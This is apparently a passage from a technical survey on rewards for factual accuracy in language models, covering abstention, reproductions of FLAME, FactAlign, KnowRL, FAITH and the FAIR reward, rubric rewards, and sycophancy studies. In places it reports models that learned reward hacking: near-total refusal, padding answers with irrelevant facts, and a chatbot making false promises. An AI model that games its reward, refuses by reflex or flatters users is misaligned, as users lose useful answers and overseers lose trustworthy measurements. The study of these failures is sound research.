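The average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training with the binary check. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false or unverifiable claims, which fell from about 21 to 5. These averages don't show whether each biography kept its most important facts.

Chat answers also became shorter, but even without the adjustment for length, Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval barely changed, from 59.4% before training to 59.3% after.

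Both the test of long answers and the training reward have a language model compare answers with retrieved passages. But the test used different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and was stricter about missing evidence, so a model that had replaced its errors with made-up claims too obscure to contradict would have scored poorly. The test would not catch an error that also appears in the documents, and it gives credit for correct but irrelevant facts.

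#### Choosing when to abstain

On short questions, the model improved mainly by declining to answer. The paper gives error rates, abstention rates after training, and accuracy on the questions the model attempted. The remaining figures in this table follow from those:

| Qwen3-8B's response | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
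| Incorrect | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| "I don't know" | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the drops in incorrect answers as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage-point drops. The relative drops are about 62% and 43%.

The model abstained selectively. Random abstention would have reduced its share of correct answers on PopQA to about 10%, but the actual share was 18%. It also kept its ability to answer. When instructed to make its best guess every time, it answered 20.6% of questions correctly on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly more than before training.

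A more demanding test compares the trained model with what the untrained model could have done by checking its own consistency. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) made this comparison in a study of 814 training runs with two other models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the model was more likely right than wrong.

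They found that models trained with an answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model using a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where the answers agreed least. Training mainly taught the model to use its existing uncertainty without the extra sampling. The same may be true of Qwen3-8B, since the binary check can't supply facts for questions outside the training set.

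The model can also end up answering "I don't know" to everything. This happened in four of six runs with the answer key in one of Yue and Vance's combinations of model and questions, despite a KL penalty and even though abstaining received only half the reward of a correct answer. The binary check gives abstaining the full reward.

### When the checker is wrong about a whole subject

Chen, Asai and colleagues used one checker with one main prompt for the binary check, and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Occasional random mistakes by a checker may do little lasting harm. Yue and Vance found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model tended to memorise it for that question, with almost no effect on new questions.

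Mistakes about a whole category spread much further. Among the 750 training questions in their study, one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. The problem wasn't visible in the model's overall accuracy or abstention rate, because it abstained less on other subjects.

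That judge worked from memory and used an unusually strict threshold. A judge given the reference answers caused no such loss, so good documents probably offer some protection. But saved pages can also contain systematic errors. If local tourist sites often misdated small footbridges, the binary check would keep rejecting correct dates, and the policy could stop giving opening dates for footbridges, even those it would have gotten right.

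## Whether the accuracy gains hold up under independent tests

The teams that developed the claim-count reward and the binary check measured their own gains, using models, questions and checkers they chose. To see whether such gains could be reproduced independently, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods, including the FAIR team's claim-count reward. They first followed each paper's setup, then compared the methods using one shared model and the same tests. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, and on the shared tests no method substantially improved on the starting model. They did not test the binary check, although another group had already tried it.

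### The other four methods

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) let a small model consult retrieved documents while writing biographies, which raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to imitate those better biographies without the documents. Its precision was 35.7%, below the 37.9% it reached when trained on biographies it had written without documents. When they used the better biographies as the preferred answers in DPO, precision fell to 23.5%. Their explanation is that the documents contained facts the model had never learned, so training taught it to make claims beyond what it had learned. FLAME therefore trains a model on its own answers to prompts that call for facts, and ranks those answers by precision.

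*FactAlign* (2024), by Huang and Chen, labels an answer good if its $F_1@100$ is above the model's own average and bad otherwise, so it does not need pairs of answers. It also uses labels for individual sentences.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason at length before answering short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, an explicit refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1. Models also earn points for using the right format and for reasoning whose facts match a knowledge base.

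Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ask the model each training question six times. If at least one answer is right, they count the model as having the knowledge. If all six answers mean the same thing, they count it as "honest". They then give the model the question with a written description of this state. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus or penalty of up to 2 points that depends on the state.

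As written, FAITH's formula gives every answer to a question the same bonus, because the state is assigned to the question. The bonus therefore cannot raise one answer's score above another's. An answer of "I don't know" also cannot get the point for correctness, because it never matches the answer key.

### Published and rebuilt results

Amatya and colleagues had to depart from the papers in some places. FLAME's code and reward models are not public, and KnowRL's released code uses a learning rate ten times the one in its paper. They wrote to all five teams about such mismatches, but had heard back only from the FAITH team when they wrote their paper. The FAITH team supplied some missing training data and confirmed that it had lost a configuration file.

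| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FLAME | Biography precision, gain over standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Chat win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | $F_1@100$, gain for a small retrained model | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL (released model) | Correct share of attempted answers | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
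| FAIR claim-count reward | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Precision, gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FLAME's accuracy gain partly held up in independent tests, but its claim to achieve that gain without reducing helpfulness did not. The substitute reward models or the newer chat judge may account for some of the difference from the original results.

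The table understates FactAlign's performance. The rebuilt run left out the general conversation data that the original mixed in, and Huang and Chen had also found a small loss without it. The model they released did better. On 190 prompts, it averaged 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for its starting model. These gains in accuracy and detail are modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

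The FAIR reward got the weakest test. The rebuilt run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the rest of the network stayed frozen. The researchers predicted before the evaluation that the gain would fall far short of the published one, and it did. The average reward hardly rose during the run, so the result is weak evidence of how this reward performs with full training.

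The small gain is for a version of FAITH without its final stage, which corrects answers using Wikipedia passages. The full published system gained about 10 points. The rebuilt model almost never refused to answer, although the method had classified 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as ones the model could not answer.

### Paying a model to refuse

KnowRL's rebuilt figures look like a success, since the released model's score nearly tripled. But its reward makes refusing attractive. If the policy has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, attempting an answer earns on average

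$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

A refusal always earns 1, while an attempt at confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $3p-1$. The two are equal at $p=2/3$, so the policy does better by refusing when its confidence is below two-thirds. The expected reward for an attempt is 1.7 at 90% confidence, 0.5 at 50%, and $-0.94$ at 2%.

The points for reasoning shift this threshold a little. In Amatya and colleagues' version, a wrong answer regains up to 1 point, depending on what share of the facts in its reasoning is supported. If half are supported, the net penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.5 points and the threshold falls to 60%.

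A threshold of two-thirds may be sensible for a medical question and too cautious for a pub quiz. The trouble here is that the model knew almost none of the answers. Amatya and colleagues gave the released model 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions. These counts follow from their percentages:

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
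| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Correct share of attempts | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The score rose because it leaves out refusals. Two correct answers out of 35 are also too few to show whether the model was good at choosing which questions to attempt. Still, the model gave 407 fewer wrong answers and only seven fewer correct ones, which a user who dislikes false answers might welcome. The average reward, counting only the points for correctness and refusal, rose from −0.74 to 0.87, close to the 1.0 that the model would get for refusing every question.

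Ren and colleagues reported a milder change. In their test of 300 questions, refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7% and errors fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, which leaves five correct answers both before and after. They also tried penalising a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, so guessing never earned a lower reward than refusing. Refusals rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess, and it ended with 78.7% of its answers wrong.

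The same reward can lead a model to refuse almost always or almost never. Four of the five rebuilt training runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. The fifth used the paper's learning rate after an initial stage of imitation, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. An early version of that imitation stage had already cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%, so reinforcement learning may have had too few refusals to reward. How often a model ends up refusing depends on its starting point and learning rate, as well as on the points the reward assigns.

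### Five methods on one model

For the shared tests, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method, again using adapters. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to TruthfulQA, and VeriScore checked about 490 biographies. The table's share of wrong SimpleQA answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and refusals.

| Training | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | TruthfulQA correct | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision |
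|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FAIR reward | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL left short answers almost unchanged, but the other two methods made them clearly worse. The starting model declined to answer 81% of SimpleQA questions. After training with the FAIR method, one of those two, it declined only 41%, and most of the extra answers were wrong.

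Only two results were significantly better than the starting model's, and both appeared after the researchers had a language model remove supported claims that did not address the prompt. One was FAITH's precision on biographies, which was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the starting model. But FAITH's biographies were about three words long and contained 0.6 claims on average. Its $F_1@20$, which also accounts for detail, was 0.036, compared with 0.325 for the starting model.

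The other was the FAIR method's $F_1@20$ on biographies, which rose by 0.017 to 0.342. This gain comes from answers of normal length, but its statistical significance depends on the claim budget. The budget of 20 was the median number of claims in an earlier group of answers. Adding the latest FAIR run to that group would raise the budget to 23, and the gain would no longer be significant.

#### What this comparison can settle

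The reward stage hardly changed the models' scores. FLAME, KnowRL, FAITH and the FAIR method all begin with an imitation stage, and models that had completed only that stage scored within 0.7 percentage points of the finished ones on short questions. The FAIR method's large drop on TruthfulQA had appeared before reinforcement learning began. On long answers, the reward stage made no significant difference. Amatya and colleagues also found no general advantage for methods that score new answers during training over those that use a fixed set. But if none of the rewards had much effect in these runs, the comparison provides little evidence about which kind works best.

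Each method was run only once, so how much the results vary by chance is unknown. All the tests are in English, and results might differ with larger models, longer training or full training of the network. FLAME was also at an unfair disadvantage because the researchers reused imitation data from their earlier rebuild. As a result, Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers by people and by Llama 2 70B rather than from its own, which breaks FLAME's central rule.

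The comparison shows that another group cannot rely on these methods to improve a new model with few resources, though the published models may still have improved.

### What the rewards paid for

Amatya and colleagues next scored the long and short answers of the shared models with the rewards of all five methods. Rewards that measure factual accuracy should roughly agree with one another and with the tests, but these did not. FLAME's reward scored the starting model's answers higher than FLAME's own. The rewards of KnowRL and FAITH scored FLAME's answers higher than the starting model's, although FLAME was not significantly more accurate on any test. The FAIR reward scored the answers of the model trained on it highest, but only because all the others lacked the required format and got −1.

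The FAIR-trained model used the required format in 83% of its biographies but in only 6% of its SimpleQA answers, so its own reward would have given most of its short answers the lowest mark. The KnowRL-trained model never produced the expected format in long answers, and KnowRL's fact check looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which an open-ended question doesn't supply.

FactAlign's $F_1@100$ rewards an answer for adding claims until it has 100 supported ones. For an answer with 46 claims, 30.5 of them supported, another claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 21% chance ($30.5/146$) of being supported. In the rebuilt run, answers became shorter but went from 7.7 to 10.0 claims per 100 words, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

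FAITH's reward accepts any answer that contains the reference answer or is part of it, so a fragment can earn the full reward. But the imitation stage, which trained the model on short reference answers, is a more direct cause of its very short biographies. Average biography length fell from 274 words to 3 during that stage, before any reward was used.

The precision term of the reward can score true statements highly even when they are off-topic. A FAIR-trained model that had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez described what garden designers do, and this answer scored 0.93. When asked about Alexandre Hohagen, the model explained the origins of the names "Alexandre" and "Hohagen" and scored 0.75. Both examples come from a first run without the relevance bonus, but adding the bonus made no measurable difference.

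It is less clear that the reward caused this habit of adding irrelevant facts. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the FAIR-trained model's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for all the models that answered at length. Removing such claims lowered its biography precision by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the starting model. On AlpacaFact, the FAIR-trained model had the larger drop, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant facts, but this short run doesn't show that the model learned to supply more of them.

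### How often the checker is wrong

All the long-answer results depend on VeriScore, which is not very stable. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. It also assigns a precision of zero to answers with no claims. Excluding these answers would raise FAITH's precision on AlpacaFact from 10% to 78%.

The choice of evidence could change whether a method appeared to improve accuracy. The FAIR-trained model scored slightly below the starting model when biographies were checked against web search results, but significantly above it when they were checked against Wikipedia. KnowRL's model scored significantly below the starting model with both sources. For short answers, replacing GPT-4o with another grader changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, but FAITH and the FAIR method still showed large losses.

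Two of the researchers then labelled the same 300 claims by hand, seeing the search results but not the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed about web support for only 78% of the claims they both labelled, so the task is hard for people too. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

Suppose VeriScore accepts 12 claims in an answer and rejects 8. Its measured precision is $12/20=0.60$. At the audit's rates, about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 2.8 of the rejected ones are really supported, which gives

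$$\frac{12\times0.97+8\times0.35}{20}\approx0.72$$

If the same rates applied to every model, true precision would be $0.35+0.62P$, where $P$ is the measured figure. A measured gap of ten points between two models would then be a true gap of about six, and their order would stay the same. But the rates could easily differ between a model that writes cautious generalities and one that writes obscure details.

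The audit has its own weaknesses. Claims on which two people agree are probably easier than average, and the sample was deliberately balanced between accepted and rejected claims.

Wrongly rejected claims lower the score only slightly, but they matter more in training. If about a third of the rejected claims deserved credit, a reward based on these verdicts would often push the policy to leave out well-supported facts.

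The relevance filter made a similar mistake. The two people agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one as irrelevant. The drops in precision after filtering therefore overstate how much of each answer was off topic.

### The claim-count and binary rewards in another group's hands

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know*, from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, compared a new method with the FAIR team's claim-count reward and the binary check. The researchers trained five models and tested them on five sets of questions that call for long answers. The table shows average VeriScore results for two of the models.

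| Model and reward | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen3-8B**, before training | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Claim-count reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 |
| Binary check | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, before training | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5 |
| Claim-count reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0 |
| Binary check | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1 |

Neither reward made much difference to Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B improved, but only by stating more facts at the same precision. Across all five models, neither reward changed average precision by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

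This conflicts with the original results. The FAIR team's reward had raised the average precision of Llama 3.1 8B by 23 points, with some of the largest gains on the hardest question set, Factory-Hard. In the new run, precision on Factory-Hard fell from 58.9% to 50.1% while recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%, so the model was writing more and a larger share of it was wrong. The binary check had made Qwen3-8B drop more than half the claims in its biographies, and nearly all the dropped claims were unsupported, but in the new run that model's biography precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

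Researchers who propose a rival method have less reason to tune the old ones. The description of the two baselines gives their formulas but not the training length or the KL penalty weight, and the binary check is sensitive to that weight. The formula for the claim-count reward also lacks the extra 1 in the denominator that had given longer answers a small advantage. These differences could matter a great deal, so the comparison does not refute the original results. But Amatya and colleagues also found no significant gain in precision from the FAIR reward on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the 23-point gain harder to treat as typical.

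The rival method uses VeriScore to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answers to draw on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8% but lowered its recall to 73.1%. In these experiments, external verification therefore helped more as a source of labelled examples than as a reward, though VeriScore supplied both the labels and the test scores.

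Strict rewards did better in a related experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their all-or-nothing reward resembles the binary check, though they did not set out to repeat it. In one version, Qwen3-4B also had to summarise its reasoning, and the checker judged that summary too. On 100 biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Each answer therefore had about 6.1 correct claims, up from 4.8, and 1.9 incorrect ones, down from 11.8. Their other model, MiMo-7B, improved less, and its correct claims per answer fell from about 3.8 to 3.1.

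They also tested whether the model would still refuse unanswerable questions when the prompt changed. Half of the training prompts for this test included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped refusing altogether, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

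## Rewards for advice, where no document settles the answer

The claim-count reward and the binary check both score statements that a document could confirm or contradict. Advice also contains such statements, but it can be bad even when all of them are true.

### One recommendation in four parts

Suppose a borrower needs a £200,000 mortgage and is choosing between an interest rate fixed for five years and one fixed for two. She mentions that she may move abroad for work in two years. An assistant replies:

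> Take the five-year fix. It charges 4.5%, compared with 5% for the two-year deal, so you'll save about £1,000 a year. Rates will probably rise, so you'll be glad you locked in.

| Part of the advice | In this answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | The two interest rates | Look them up on the lenders' websites |
| Inference | The five-year deal is cheaper | Redo the arithmetic and look for missing premises |
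| Fit | The deal suits this borrower | Ask about her plans and what she wants |
| Predicted result | Rates will rise | Wait and see |

A claim checker would find both rates on the lenders' websites, and the arithmetic is right. But if the five-year deal has a 3% charge for repaying early and the borrower moves after two years, she will have saved £2,000 in interest but will owe £6,000, leaving her £4,000 worse off. (These figures ignore the gradual repayment of the loan.) A claim checker would miss this because it only examines what an answer contains, and this answer never mentions the charge.

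A more thorough search could find the charge, but not how likely the borrower is to move. If she stays and can still get 4.5% in two years, the five-year deal leaves her £2,000 better off, so on average it is the better choice only if her chance of moving is below one in three. A good adviser would ask how likely she is to move before recommending anything.

Evidence from health questions also suggests that well-sourced statements don't necessarily make good advice. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI-written overviews above the search results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. They also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6%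 for completeness, so much of the problem was missing information.

How well the sources supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy score. Noise may be part of the reason, since the program that checked the sources disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements. Errors like these can hide a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

### Scoring advice against a list of criteria

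A *rubric reward* replaces the search for documents with a list of things that a good answer to this particular question should do. Each criterion has a weight. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

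where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One question in the training data is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

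The table applies the paper's weights to two invented answers. The first recommends the full 780 at once but warns about correcting too fast. The second recommends 150, explains why in one sentence and shows no arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with a warning | Correct dose, briefly explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
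| Explains why to give only part of the total | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes how severe the condition is | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **2.9/5.3 = 0.55** | **2.6/5.3 = 0.49** |

The answer that recommends five times the reference dose gets the higher reward. Every verdict in the table is correct, so a better judge wouldn't help. The problem comes from adding up the points, which lets good working make up for a dangerous recommendation.

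Developers can reduce this problem with negative points. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a version that subtracts penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and sets any negative total to zero. If the positive criteria are worth 12 points and an answer meets them all but loses 8 points for a dangerous dose, it scores (12 − 8)/12, or 0.33. Penalties only work for mistakes that the writer of the criteria foresaw.

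Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, perhaps because a judge can let one failure decide the rating. But a single rating makes the reward harder to inspect.

### Where the criteria get their knowledge

The judge in the bicarbonate example doesn't have to supply the right dose, because the criterion contains it. If the figure came from a physician, the rubric gives the judge outside knowledge, much as a retrieved document would. If a model wrote the figure from memory, the judge is comparing the answer with another model's output, so it is still applying the plausibility standard, only through smaller questions.

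Most of the criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* fall between these two cases. A language model wrote them with access to a reference answer, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for an expert. To test how much that access mattered, they used different rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 health conversations, then scored it on 1,000 others using criteria written by physicians.

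| Reward in training | Score |
|---|---:|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |

Criteria written without any outside information still raised the score by eight points over a plain rating. Dividing a judgement into parts seems to help even when it adds no knowledge, possibly because the judge overlooks less. Using the reference answer added about four more points. Physicians' criteria did no better than the model's, but the model's expertise came from the reference answers. The test also uses a rubric, so it favours every rubric method to some extent.

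Criteria that a model writes unaided can also make a judge much worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone. The questions covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and GPT-4o had written both answers, so general criteria probably drew attention to qualities that had little to do with which answer was correct.

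Accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o was given sample answers before writing its criteria, and to 73.3% with a longer procedure. That procedure split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, dropped duplicates and gave less weight to criteria that tended to give the same result. It also removed criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This step assumes that the stronger model is usually right, so it could remove a criterion that exposes a mistake typical of that model.

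### HealthBench and disagreement among physicians

The physicians' criteria in these studies come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria worth between −10 and +10 points apiece. Under one criterion, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Under another, it loses 8 for advising a patient to take a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

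Physicians often disagree about those decisions. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 examples, using a measure of agreement on which identical verdicts score 1. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians scored 0.707, while agreement among physicians scored 0.681.

A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other simply by giving the majority view, so higher agreement doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 judges medical answers better than a physician. Suppose each physician gives the profession's majority view on 80% of the criteria and departs from it independently on the rest. Two physicians then agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), but a grader that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them 80% of the time. If most physicians share a mistaken belief, such a grader will repeat it.

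*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, shows a similar amount of disagreement. It has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases, and two groups of physicians judged the same answers from eleven models. On the same kind of measure, agreement between the two groups was 0.772, and GPT-5.1's agreement with them averaged 0.759. A much smaller model trained on physicians' verdicts reached 0.826. GPT-5.1 was also stricter than the physicians, marking 37% of the criteria as met when they marked more than half.

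In a test of simulated medical consultations, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that narrow criteria written for a specific case gave fairly consistent rankings. Broad ratings of how clearly the doctor or AI explained things, or how well they addressed the patient's concerns, were much less consistent. These qualities are close to the "fit" part of advice, so a rubric may be least reliable for judging fit, which documents can't check either.

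#### What physicians themselves leave out

Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, and another group of physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. The answers may have been poor, and most of the physicians in the pool were still in training. But busy doctors also leave out much that is true and relevant. A reward that gives credit for all 30 criteria would train a policy to write longer answers than a patient might want.

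OpenAI tried to limit this in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' work that it released in April 2026. According to a summary in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Even so, on questions about patient care, OpenAI's assistant for clinicians scored 51.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 42.7. OpenAI deliberately filled the test with hard cases, so neither score measures how often ordinary advice is good.

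Collecting expert criteria is now a large operation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers and that their feedback becomes criteria for measuring later answers.

### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a judge that makes fewer mistakes produces a better policy, and the answer depends on what else changes along with the judge's accuracy.

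In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same judge assess answers in two ways, either giving a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or rating from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in every setting, but training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

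The likely reason is that ratings separate answers that would otherwise tie. If a true-or-false judge passes four answers that explain a drug's side effects with varying care, the policy has nothing to learn from. Ratings of 6, 7, 7 and 9 would give it something to learn from, even if each is a little off. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and they were usually more consistent when the researchers repeated the same judgement.

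The gains were modest. The largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test of research questions, and several others were within the normal variation between runs. With a weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. Lower accuracy also accompanied worse training results elsewhere in the study, where judging all criteria in a single call usually made verdicts less accurate and tended to produce slightly worse policies.

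Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where a smaller but more accurate judge produced a better-scoring policy than a larger one. Instead of having a 1.7-billion-parameter model write out its verdicts, they trained a simple classifier to read them from the model's internal activity. This judge scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o, compared with 0.609 for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the smaller judge improved its score on a set of science questions from 0.232 to 0.643, while the policy trained with the larger judge reached 0.594.

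The choice of judge may matter less when all the options are fairly good. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three judges, ranging from a 32-billion-parameter model to a leading commercial one, and the policies trained with each were of similar quality. The commercial judge favoured longer answers.

#### Removing unstable verdicts

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. *RAR²* (2026) describes how to find the criteria that cause this by having the judge apply each one several times to each of 16 answers. If the judge passes one answer five times out of five and another never, the criterion separates them reliably. If it passes one three times and the other twice, the difference could easily be chance.

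Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance that comes from real differences between answers, and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance from the judge changing its mind. After $K$ judgements of each answer, the reliable share of the variation in average verdicts is

$$\rho_K=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K}$$

With $\sigma_B^2=0.04$ and $\sigma_W^2=0.20$, one judgement gives a reliability of 0.17, and five raise it to 0.50. The method keeps a criterion if its reliability is probably at least 0.50, or if there is too little evidence to tell.

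Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Filtering them out raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.7% to 74.3%. But stability alone is not enough, because making the judge always choose its most likely next word made its verdicts more stable but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

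Improving the grading criteria can help as much as improving the verdicts. *RubricArmor* (2026) and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) each compared several ways of generating criteria, and in both, the policies trained with the highest-quality criteria performed best overall. But language models graded the final answers in nearly all of these studies, so some of the gains could come from policies learning what graders score highly without giving better advice.

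### When the person who asked gives the rating

The borrower knows more about her own plans than any physician, lender or judge, so it seems sensible to let users rate advice themselves, at least on whether it suits them. But people also like to hear that they are right. Preference data already contain some of this bias, and a reward based on users' clicks apparently made it worse in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

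In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how such advice affects people. They found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

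People who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A reward based on these ratings would favour the model that made people less willing to apologise. The ratings were probably sincere, since the participants had just had a pleasant conversation and could not know how the conflict would turn out. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, so the effect on their actual behaviour could be smaller. Some participants may have been right about their conflicts, but flattery raised the ratings without giving people any better reason to believe they were right.

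### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the advice shapes those expectations. A policy can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. If the user rates the advice after finding out what happened, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

Waiting for real results is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues simulated them in *RLHS*, whose shopping chatbot learned to make false promises when trained on immediate ratings. Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, adds steps between the advice and the rating:

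1. The chatbot advises a simulated customer.
2. The customer decides whether to buy something, and what.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as discovering that the new television does not have 8K resolution.
4. The rater compares two such conversations knowing how each one ended.
5. The chatbot trains on these comparisons in the usual way.

When chatbots were trained on hindsight feedback, customers' satisfaction and their actual results improved together, under both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. The researchers then tested the chatbots on real people, and those who used the hindsight-trained one were more satisfied and more successful in getting what they wanted, even though its training used only simulated feedback.

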